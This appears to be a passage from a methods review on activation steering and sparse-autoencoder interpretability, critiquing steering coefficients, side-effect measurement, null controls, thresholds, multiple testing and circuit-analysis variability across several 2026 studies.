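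## Intervention strength and side effects

Comparing a feature fairly with its controls requires interventions of equal strength. A coefficient $c$ alone doesn't give the strength, because the same push has less effect on a longer activation. The table compares coefficients with the average activation length in the three models that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered.

| Model | Average activation length | Size of c = 10 | Largest coefficient in the model's standard range | Size of that coefficient |
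|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 0.6% | 1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 1.3% | 400 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 29% | 10 | 29% |

Even the average length can mislead. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to an activation of length 1,577 should make the activation $\sqrt{1 + (1000/1577)^2} \approx 1.18$ times as long, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured 1.57. They attribute this to the shorter activations of the generated text, which average about 840, yet they state that they took the measurement on the prompt. A likelier cause is a few extremely long activations in the prompt. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes residual-stream lengths as heavy-tailed, so a few tokens can dominate the average. If nine activations have length 840 and one has length 8,200, the average is about 1,576, but adding the vector makes the nine 1.56 times as long and barely changes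 the length of the tenth.

### What papers mean by a coefficient

Papers also define the coefficient differently. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) adds a multiple of the decoder column and doesn't state whether the column has length one. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, multiply a unit direction by both the coefficient and a scale factor for the layer. Suppose the average activation has length 100, the decoder column has length 1, and the feature's current activation is 3. A coefficient of 2 then has these effects:

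| Definition of the coefficient | Used in | Push along the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the unit direction | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | 2 |
| Multiple of the decoder column | *No Matter Who You Are* | 2, or 4 if the column had length 2 |
| Multiple of the unit direction and a layer factor | Ong and colleagues | 200, if the factor is the average length |
| Value at which to clamp the activation | *Steering LLMs?* | −1 |
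| Multiple of the feature's current activation | *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* | 6 |

Under the last definition, a coefficient of −1 removes the feature, and no coefficient affects a feature that is inactive.

The papers also differ in which tokens they intervene on. Ong and colleagues intervene on every token, as do Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, while *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) intervenes only on the tokens after the prompt.

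### The Llama 3.1 replication

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* repeated the main experiments from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers, and reproduced the basic results. Steering with a coffee feature in layer 18 at a coefficient of 2 changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

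The useful strength varied by feature. A feature labelled "references to the effects of coffee on health" made the model mention coffee at a coefficient of 5. At 6 and 8 the model named hot tea before mentioning coffee, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. Other features had no visible effect below 10.

Context also affected whether a feature fired. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. Steering against a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, at a strength of −10, also removed the word "exposure" from a sentence about photography.

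The paper presents these as selected examples. It shows one 70-token completion per setting, sampled with a fixed seed. A slight change in the model's probabilities could turn "coffee" into "tea" in a single sample, so the switch between 5 and 6 may not reflect a general change in behaviour. The paper also doesn't include random directions for comparison. The examples are a good reason not to assume that a coefficient works across features or layers, but they can't show how often steering fails.

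The replication also criticizes an earlier test by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, who steered 29 features and found that coefficients from −5 to 5 did not significantly reduce scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A feature with no effect would also pass this test. A capability score is therefore informative only alongside a measurement of the intended effect at the same coefficient.

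### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen propose a grid of experiments to replace the usual test of one feature at one strength. The rows are a single feature, several features together and random directions, and the columns are coefficients. They applied it to feature 26221 in Qwen, labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 completions each, gave these results:

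| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Completions flagged as degenerate | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Diversity of vocabulary, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

If the label is accurate, amplifying the feature should not make disclaimers less common. At +500, however, the model mostly replaced them with contemplative text in which it described itself as deep in introspection. Testing only at −1,000 would have seemed to confirm the label.

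But most of the text at +500 was damaged. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call a completion intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its vocabulary is varied enough. Only 12 of the 96 completions at +500 were intact, compared with 89 without steering.

Steering a similar feature in Gemma damaged the text less. At strength −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Diversity stayed at 0.98, and 88.9% of completions were intact. This result is weaker evidence against the label, because turning down a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, and something has to replace them. It does show that the direction also affects pronoun choice, which the label doesn't mention. The Qwen result conflicts more directly with its label but comes mostly from damaged text.

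Damage to a model's output can easily look like a change in behaviour. Intervening on another Qwen feature at a strength of +1,000 reduced the rate of philosophical words from 48.6% to 1.4%, but 88.9% of the completions were word loops or nonsense.

### Steering three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next suppressed the disclaimer feature together with features for philosophy of mind and wonder. Adding three unit directions makes a longer push than the coefficient suggests. From the cosines between the three directions, its length is

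$$\lVert \hat w_1 + \hat w_2 + \hat w_3 \rVert = \sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

so a joint coefficient of −500 moves the activation by about 955. Suppressing one feature at −500 left recipes and instructions intact. Joint suppression at −500 filled some of them with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in a recipe for tomato soup.

Comparing joint and single-feature interventions at the same coefficient would exaggerate the effect of combining features, because the joint intervention applies a larger total push. Amplifying the three features together by +500 put philosophical words in 88.9% of the recipes and instructions. Amplifying the philosophy feature alone put them in none at +500, but in 55.6% at +1,000, where the total push was about the same as in the joint intervention. In Llama, joint suppression at −10 damaged 20.8% of recipes and instructions, while suppressing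 a single feature damaged none at −10 and 12.5% at −17.9, which matches the length of the joint push. The intervals for 20.8% and 12.5% overlap heavily, so much of the apparent joint effect in Llama may come from the size of the push.

In Qwen, the researchers therefore compared three interventions that changed the activation's length and angle by similar amounts:

| Intervention | Coefficient | Length relative to no steering | Completions with placeholder codes | Flagged as degenerate | Diversity |
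|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature | −1,000 | 1.57 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features together | −500 | 1.50 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| 50 random directions | −1,000 | 1.58 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Five triples of unrelated features, matched in length to the original triple, produced no placeholder codes in 360 completions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that each of the original three features can be replaced, but that the three together are necessary for filling a text with meaningful content.

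The evidence that feature directions cause a distinctive kind of damage is stronger than the evidence that they cause more damage than random directions. The placeholder detector matches uppercase codes in brackets and strings such as "Vc. 100+", patterns that appear to come from the joint condition's own outputs. It would miss other kinds of damage. On the general measure, random directions did worse than the three features, and the unrelated triples had 8.3% to 54.2% of their completions flagged. According to the paper's abstract, feature directions damage unrelated tasks while random directions do not, but for Qwen this holds only for placeholder text.

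### Six prompts and seventy-two completions

The reported 95% Wilson intervals for placeholder text are 4.8% to 18.7% for the joint condition and 0.11% to 0.54% for random directions. They don't overlap, but they treat every completion as independent, and the 72 joint completions came from only six prompts. Four of the seven placeholder cases came from the recipe, two from instructions for changing a tyre, one from an introspective question, and none from the other three prompts.

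Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recognise this problem in general. They also resampled whole prompts for the 87.5% disclaimer rate, which widened the interval from 79.4–92.7% to 77.1–96.9%, but they report no such interval for the placeholder comparison.

Resampling the six prompts gives a range of about 1% to 21% for the joint condition, still above the random directions' interval. But resampling is unreliable with so few prompts, and a t interval based on each prompt's rate runs from below zero to about 24%. Six prompts are too few to show that the effect would hold for prompts in general.

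The effect on the recipe prompt is much clearer. Joint suppression produced placeholder text in 4 of 12 completions, while random directions did so in 2 of 400, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The authors also make this comparison and call it the sharper one.

Ong and colleagues handled repeated sampling better. They generated 20 completions for each of 96 prompts across five coefficients, estimated one slope per prompt, and tested whether the average slope differed from zero. Extra completions make each prompt's slope more precise but don't count as extra prompts.

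### Why the detectors missed the damage

The standard detector in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study flags a completion if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. Text that keeps repeating "high-pressure, and" passes, because no word immediately follows itself.

To catch this, they divided the number of distinct words in a completion by its total word count. When they amplified the three features together by +500, this ratio fell to 0.35 of its ordinary value, equivalent to a 100-word answer going from 66 distinct words to 23. The detector flagged none of the recipes and instructions produced at that setting, and none were intact.

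Diversity misses other failures. At a joint coefficient of −1,000, diversity stayed at 0.95 while the detector flagged 30.6% of completions. One unrelated triple had a diversity of 1.17, which is higher than normal, yet the detector flagged 54.2% of its completions. A report needs to include both measures, or a better one, along with examples of the text.

Another common measure is how predictable the steered text is to the unsteered model. The placeholder text was correctly flagged, with an average surprise 4.4 times the baseline. But comma-separated repetition from another feature passed at 1.3 times the baseline, while the contemplative voice failed at 6.8 times. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen explain that repetition is predictable while a real change of voice is surprising. This explanation is incomplete, because most of the contemplative text was repetitive too. Human ratings would help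 settle these cases, but they had none. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found a more useful relationship in a larger Qwen model. Under uniform steering, a similar measure rose with the coefficient as judged coherence fell. Predictability can supplement a coherence measure but can't be assumed to replace one.

### SteerCheck

Pushes of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead match directions by their effect on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour. They measure it with the KL divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as the probabilities move apart. For a small push along direction $v$, the average divergence is approximately

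$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^\top F v$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is 0.02 for one unit direction and 0.0002 for another, reaching $\kappa = 0.1$ takes a coefficient of about 3.2 for the first and 32 for the second. At equal length, the first would disturb the predictions 100 times as much.

SteerCheck chooses each coefficient on the neutral prompts alone, so nobody can tune it to the behaviour being tested. It then compares the steering vector with three families of null controls:

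- Isotropic directions can point anywhere in activation space.
- PCA directions lie within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised directions come from the same paired examples as the tested vector, but a coin flip decides which member of each pair counts as positive.

The main test used a difference-of-means vector, not an SAE feature, to try to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong). The vector raised the average score on 128 items by 4.23.

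| Controls | 95th percentile of their effects | Controls that matched or beat the vector | Adjusted p-value | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Fail |

The p-value had to be below 0.01. The vector also had to beat all three families on its seventh-lowest item, to ensure that a good average didn't hide harm on some questions. It failed all three comparisons, so the overall verdict was negative. Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how often this part of the test would detect a real effect.

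The sign-randomised controls were hard to beat partly because many resembled the tested vector. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The vector's failure against these controls doesn't show that unrelated directions work equally well. Beating isotropic directions doesn't show that the tested direction is unique either, because directions with a cosine near 0.3 produced 73% of its effect, while isotropic controls produced about a quarter on average. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the controls' cosines with the tested vector so readers can see how different the controls were.

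A vector meant to make the model continue English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector meant to make text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, none of these passes held under slightly weaker statistical assumptions.

The sycophancy vectors also had an off-target effect. Luo and colleagues tested two models with two scoring methods on 64 facts, once with a user who was wrong about the fact and once with a user who was right. Steering raised the score for correcting a wrong user in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model disagree with users in general. When people rated DeepSeek's written answers, however, the share of correct answers rose by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and didn't fall when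 the user was right. The same vector can therefore appear to reduce sycophancy or just to increase disagreement, depending on how researchers measure its effect.

Matching by disturbance could apply to SAE features without change, but sign randomisation needs paired examples, so SAE features would need a different control. The neutral prompts and the 16-token horizon both affect the match, so a report should state them.

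### Which side effects to measure

Testing on a few familiar benchmarks may miss most side effects. Ong and colleagues steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as initiative or concision, and had another model score every completion on 67 behaviours. Within the range of coefficients that didn't cause degeneration, 33–50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, typically 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

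The effects between traits were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict these asymmetries because it is the same whichever trait is steered. A low cosine similarity with the refusal direction was also no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

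Their vectors were differences of means, so the rates may not apply to SAE features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which studies how easily SAE features steer refusal, defers off-target effects to future work.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including SAE steering, on two Gemma models. For each strength, they subtracted the steered score from the unsteered score on the same prompts. The scores covered fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Any activation-steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused greater side effects overall. On non-English prompts, the intended effect often survived, but relevance and fluency tended to fall further. Measurements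 on the tuning prompts may therefore underestimate side effects.

### Choosing the coefficient to report

Reporting only the best coefficient in a sweep makes an effect look larger than it is. Suppose a feature has no effect and a researcher tests 14 coefficients, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best result will average about 8.5 points above zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a form of this problem. For some tests, they chose each method's coefficient using the same English prompts on which they measured its performance. Their selection score combined concept, relevance and fluency, so it didn't account for losses in mathematics or safety. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the coefficient on separate prompts or, as in SteerCheck, by a rule that doesn't use the target behaviour.

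A single slope can't replace a sweep of coefficients. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that a slope and an effect at one coefficient agree only when the response is linear and proportional, a condition its own data don't meet. Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from a straight line, but they had already excluded coefficients that caused degeneration, so readers need the range of coefficients as well as the slope.

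A report on the Qwen disclaimer feature could truthfully state that steering by +500 cut disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% with no degeneration detected. The full sweep would show that suppressing the feature at −1,000 also nearly eliminated disclaimers. The rule for choosing +500 would show whether the researchers had picked the most striking result, and a clearly defined coherence measure would show that only 12 of 96 completions were intact. Off-target prompts would show how far the change spread. Two automated labellers were given steered completions that included recipes and car repairs, and both described a philosophical framing applied "indiscriminately to any topic".

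## Thresholds and choices of analysis

Besides the steering coefficient, other choices can decide a result. Between recording activations and making a control claim, researchers usually apply several thresholds to decide whether a feature is active, matches a concept, has a good label and affects the output, and whether that effect is statistically significant. For every threshold, a report should state the value, the unit, the reason for choosing it, the date the researchers fixed it, and the result at neighbouring values. The table explains the unit and the neighbouring values for each threshold.

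| Verdict | Example of a cut-off | What the unit must specify | Neighbouring result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Among the 16 highest scores on a token | Whether the cut-off is a rank or an activation value, and whether it applies to a token or a whole text | How many features change status when the cut-off moves slightly |
| Matched to a concept | Absolute cosine of at least 0.90 | Whether the cosine ignores sign, and where the concept's direction came from | Matches at 0.85 and 0.95 |
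| Well labelled | Label score of at least 0.80 | Scoring method, texts, labelling model, and the score at chance | Features that pass on a second draw of texts |
| Causally relevant | Output change of at least 0.01 | The measure of change, and the strength of the intervention | Candidates left at 0.005 and 0.02 |
| Significant | p below 0.05 | The null hypothesis, and the number of features tested | The verdict at 0.01 and after correction |

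### Features just below the activation cut-off

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest scores on each token, and three features score 5.00, 3.00 and 2.99. Their activations are then 5, 3 and 0. If an edit earlier in the model lowers the second score by 0.02, the activations become 5, 0 and 2.99. A change of 0.02 in one score has changed two activations by about 3 and replaced one of the two active features.

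Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Zeroing one active feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose activations fall smoothly to zero, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change.

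Attribution graphs predict how each feature affects the features at later layers. The usual graph assumes that the same features stay active after an intervention. Li's version predicts every feature's new score and reapplies the TopK rule, which cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 of the true change in one Pythia-70M pair.

The new graph predicted features better than the usual one but predicted the model's output worse. When Li wrote each graph's predicted activations back into the model on a test of subject-verb agreement, the new graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li attributes this to the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The test held that part fixed, but in the real model it also changes and cancels much of the turnover among features. A report that a feature "switched off" after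 an intervention may therefore describe a drop from 16th to 17th place with little effect on the output. Readers could check this if the report gave the feature's score along with the cut-off.

The cut-off also makes dictionaries look more different than they are. Li tried to rebuild the graph of one SAE from the features of another trained from a different random seed. The reconstruction scored 0.85 with all of the second SAE's features and 0.47 with only its active ones, where 1 is an exact match. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%.

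### Label scores and benchmark scores

A threshold on label quality assumes that a feature would get roughly the same score if someone repeated the scoring. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B by varying one step of the scoring at a time. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

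$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score across repetitions. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score in each repetition, and researchers usually call values below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table lists Pythia first and Apertus second. Purity measures whether a feature activates strongly only for the labelled concept.

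| Step varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

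Every score proved unreliable when only the random draw changed, though the averages do not show this. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another only about as much as chance would predict. A paper that displays its ten best-labelled features might therefore have displayed ten different ones with a second draw.

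Some of the low values are to be expected. A feature that responds to program code should score differently on Wikipedia, although this can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, two broad collections of mostly web text. ICC also falls when the features are all about equally well labelled, because even small errors then change their order. It is more surprising that fuzzing scores changed substantially here when only the wording of the label changed, since fuzzing agreed best with human raters in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues. The study used a single scoring model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact values may not hold for other pipelines.

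Comparisons between whole SAEs have similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard suite for such comparisons. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, two single runs must differ by about $2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

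| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes using five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The average label score is stable here, although van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for individual features were unstable. Errors in individual scores partly cancel in an average.

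Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) are closer to a control claim, because both ablate features and measure the effect, though on probes rather than on the model's output. SCR tests whether ablation removes a bias from a probe. TPP tests whether ablation harms the intended probe more than related ones. With 50 features ablated, the TPP scores of two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to tell the SAEs apart, and a typical score is only 0.094.

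Both metrics also depend on how many features the researcher ablates. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features he knew, and compared their SCR scores with how closely they had recovered those features. The correlation was 0.65 with 10 features ablated, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 features ablated, a perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics.

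He also trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants better than chance, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. These results describe whole dictionaries from one language model, so they don't give an error margin for any single feature.

### An output filter that removed most candidates or none

*Look Before You Steer* documents one threshold well and another poorly. The study began each experiment with the 300 features that most distinguished safety-related prompts from neutral text. It then clamped each feature and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities:

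$$\delta = \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lvert p_{\text{steered}} - p_{\text{base}} \rvert$$

averaged over a set of prompts. The filter removed features with $\delta$ below 0.01. Since $\delta$ runs from 0 to 2, that value means that clamping shifted half a percentage point of probability from some tokens to others.

| Condition | Candidates left out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 |
| Each of the five other Gemma-2 conditions | 100 |
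| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both layers | 300 |

The same cut-off therefore removed three-quarters of the candidates in one condition and none in another. *Look Before You Steer* suggests that this is because Llama's larger dictionary contains more features relevant to refusal. The clamp may also have pushed Llama harder, since its activations were about a twentieth as long as Gemma-2-2B's in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measurements. To choose between these explanations, readers would need the clamp value relative to activation length and the number of candidates that pass at other cut-offs.

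The Gemma feature counts are exactly 100 in five different conditions. A cut-off on a continuous quantity alone would be unlikely to produce this, so the selection probably also used another rule, such as a cap on the number of features kept.

The study handles its behavioural threshold better. It defines a feature's steerability as the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate by at least 0.10. Rephrasing the prompts in pilot runs moved the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, so a rise of 10 points is unlikely to come from wording alone. The study also repeats the analysis with thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20. In one condition, the share of features that never reached the threshold rose from 3% at 0.05 to 30% at 0.20, but the main correlations stayed stable.

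The threshold applies to refusals that contain stock phrases such as "I cannot", because a keyword search counted the refusals. In a check, the search found only 46 of the 80 refusals that an independent judge identified. If it misses the same share at every strength, a measured rise of 10 points corresponds to a real rise of about 17.

The study applies a third rule inconsistently. It counts a condition as "well-identified" if fewer than half of its features fail to reach the threshold and the text stays coherent. One Gemma-2-9B condition had 46% failures, which is under the limit, but the study first lists it as not well-identified and later includes it in a table of well-identified conditions.

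### False positives and the number of controls

The smallest dictionaries in that study have 16,384 features. If none had any effect and a researcher tested each at the 0.05 level, about 819 would pass by chance ($16{,}384 \times 0.05$), so a list of 800 significant features would not be evidence that any of them has an effect.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 300 candidates, a p-value must be at most $0.05/300 = 1/6{,}000$. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it takes many controls to reach such a small p-value. If $b$ of $K$ random controls have an effect at least as large as the tested feature's, then

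$$p = \frac{b+1}{K+1}$$

*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) explains the added 1. If the feature has no special effect, its result is another draw from the same distribution as the controls, so it counts as one of $K+1$ draws. For the same reason, p can't be zero (*Permutation p-values should never be zero*, 2016). Its smallest possible value is $1/(K+1)$, which occurs when no control matches the feature.

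| Features tested | Largest p-value that passes | Fewest controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 300 | 1/6,000 | 5,999 |
| 16,384 | 1/327,680 | 327,679 |

Luo and colleagues used 320 controls in each of three families, so their smallest possible p-value was 1/321, or about 0.003. They report an adjusted value of 0.009, which is that minimum tripled to account for the three comparisons. That many controls is enough to test one steering vector but far too few to test 300 candidates.

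Choosing the feature on separate data reduces the number of tests to one, which needs only 19 controls. The researcher ranks the 300 candidates on one set of prompts and tests only the best one on new prompts. If its lead on the first set came from chance, the lead should disappear on the second. Guo and colleagues split their data this way, using 7,063 prompts to choose the candidates and a separate 1,755 for every intervention and estimate.

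Testing the selected direction on new prompts removes the effect of chance in the old prompts, but not the advantage of having picked the best of many directions. Suppose that random directions really do differ in how much they affect refusal, and that the 300 candidates are no better than random. The best candidate will still have a strong effect on new prompts. If the measurements are precise, it beats all 19 fresh controls with probability 300/319, or 94%, instead of the intended 5%. A fair control in that case is the best of another 300 random directions. Nineteen such controls take 5,700 directions, almost as many as the Bonferroni correction requires. Splitting the data therefore reduces the number of directions needed when the rival explanation is noise in the prompts, but reduces it only slightly when the rival explanation is that any large search finds a strong direction.

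Researchers can also pool the controls. *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (2026) analyses a method in which researchers run $K$ controls for each of $m$ candidates and compare every candidate with all $m(K+1)$ results. With 300 candidates and 19 controls each, the smallest p-value is again 1/6,000. Pooling is valid only under certain conditions, and its guarantee covers the candidates as a group, not each one separately. If one candidate's controls vary much more than another's, for instance, the pooled comparison can be too lenient for the first and too strict for the second.

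### False-discovery control with knockoffs

Researchers often don't need to avoid every false positive. Someone looking for features to study further may accept that a tenth of those selected will be false. The expected share of false positives among the selected features is called the false discovery rate. Guo and colleagues controlled it with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when choosing their candidates. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $iq/m$, where $q$ is the accepted rate, and keeps the features with the $i$ smallest p-values. With 300 candidates and $q = 0.1$, thirty features pass together if each has a p-value of at most 0.01, which requires only 99 controls. A single strong feature among the 300 would need 2,999 controls to pass alone.

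Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the same rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. He looked for features of Pythia-70M related to the sentiment of movie reviews:

1. From an SAE with 32,768 features, he took the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences, each labelled positive or negative.
2. For every feature, he generated a random copy designed to keep its correlations with the other features, without using the sentiment labels.
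3. He fitted one logistic regression to predict the label from all 1,024 originals and copies. Each feature's score was $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's.
4. He selected every feature whose score was at least $\tau$, the smallest value of $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least $t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least $t$. With $q = 0.1$, Enkhbayar obtained $\tau = 0.158$ and selected 129 features. By the formula, at most 11 features can have lost by that margin, since $12/129$ is below 0.1 and $13/129$ is above it. The formula also requires any selection at this rate to contain at least ten features, so the method can't be used to confirm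 a single one.

The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its copy would leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of his top features fired on only 5.2% of the sentences. A normally distributed copy doesn't match the distribution of such a feature, so the 10% rate is at best approximate. Enkhbayar correctly states in the abstract that the guarantee depends on a Gaussian approximation of the real distribution, but claims in the introduction that the method needs no assumption of normality.

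Even with perfect copies, the result supports less than Enkhbayar claims. The 10% is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so more than 13 of these 129 features could be false. The copies are also random, so drawing them again might lead to a somewhat different selection. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise, but the method limits only false positives and can miss real features. For example, two nearly identical features may both go unselected because neither adds much once the other is in the regression.

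He also cites a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the scores of selected and rejected features as evidence of real signal, but any threshold on a score separates the scores above it from those below. If the scores were normally distributed noise and he selected the top quarter, the same formula would give a d of about 2.7.

The regression also predicts people's ratings of the reviews rather than the model's output, so like any discovery score it does not establish a causal effect, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. To support a control claim, a researcher would have to compute p-values from steering or ablation results and control the error rate across those tests.

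### A sweep of 1,320 circuit analyses

Each choice described so far can change a verdict by itself. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices together in a study of circuits, not SAE features. A circuit is a subset of the connections between a model's components that supposedly carries out a task. The model was GPT-2 Small, and the task was indirect object identification, the choice between "John" and "Mary" described earlier.

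The seven choices were the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the source of the replacement activations, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed. Mahale took every option from a published implementation. The sweep ran circuit discovery 1,320 times and applied every combination of four metrics and three size thresholds to each run, for 15,840 complete analyses. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement of its location in the model and its size, such as "early layers, distributed".

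Of these analyses, 7,561 produced a statement. Mahale's agreement share $\pi^*$ is the share that produced the most common one:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of analyses that led to statement $c$ and $N$ is the total. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements. If four of ten analyses say A, three say B and three say C, then $\pi^*$ is 0.4. Of the 90 ordered pairs, $4 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 + 3 \times 2 = 24$ agree, so the flip rate is $66/90$, or 73%.

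The real figures were almost the same, with a $\pi^*$ of 0.411 and a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement was that the behaviour is in the early layers and involves many components. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers and involves few. Two researchers could therefore use the same software on the same model, make different choices that each could defend with a citation, and publish contradictory accounts.

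Fixing the evaluation metric for everyone lowers the flip rate to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice leaves it above 70%, including the random seed, at 73.1%. Readers would therefore learn very little about how stable the conclusion is if a paper reported only the seed.

The headline figures depend heavily on circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.1%, which is still high for a claim as coarse as "early", "middle" or "late".

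The surviving analyses are also an uneven sample. The size rule produced no circuit in 52.3% of cases. It rejected 13 of the 3,960 analyses that used the comprehensiveness metric and 3,083 of the 3,960 that used the sufficiency metric. As a result, 52% of the statements come from analyses that used comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25%, and $\pi^*$ partly reflects which metric's analyses passed the rule most often.

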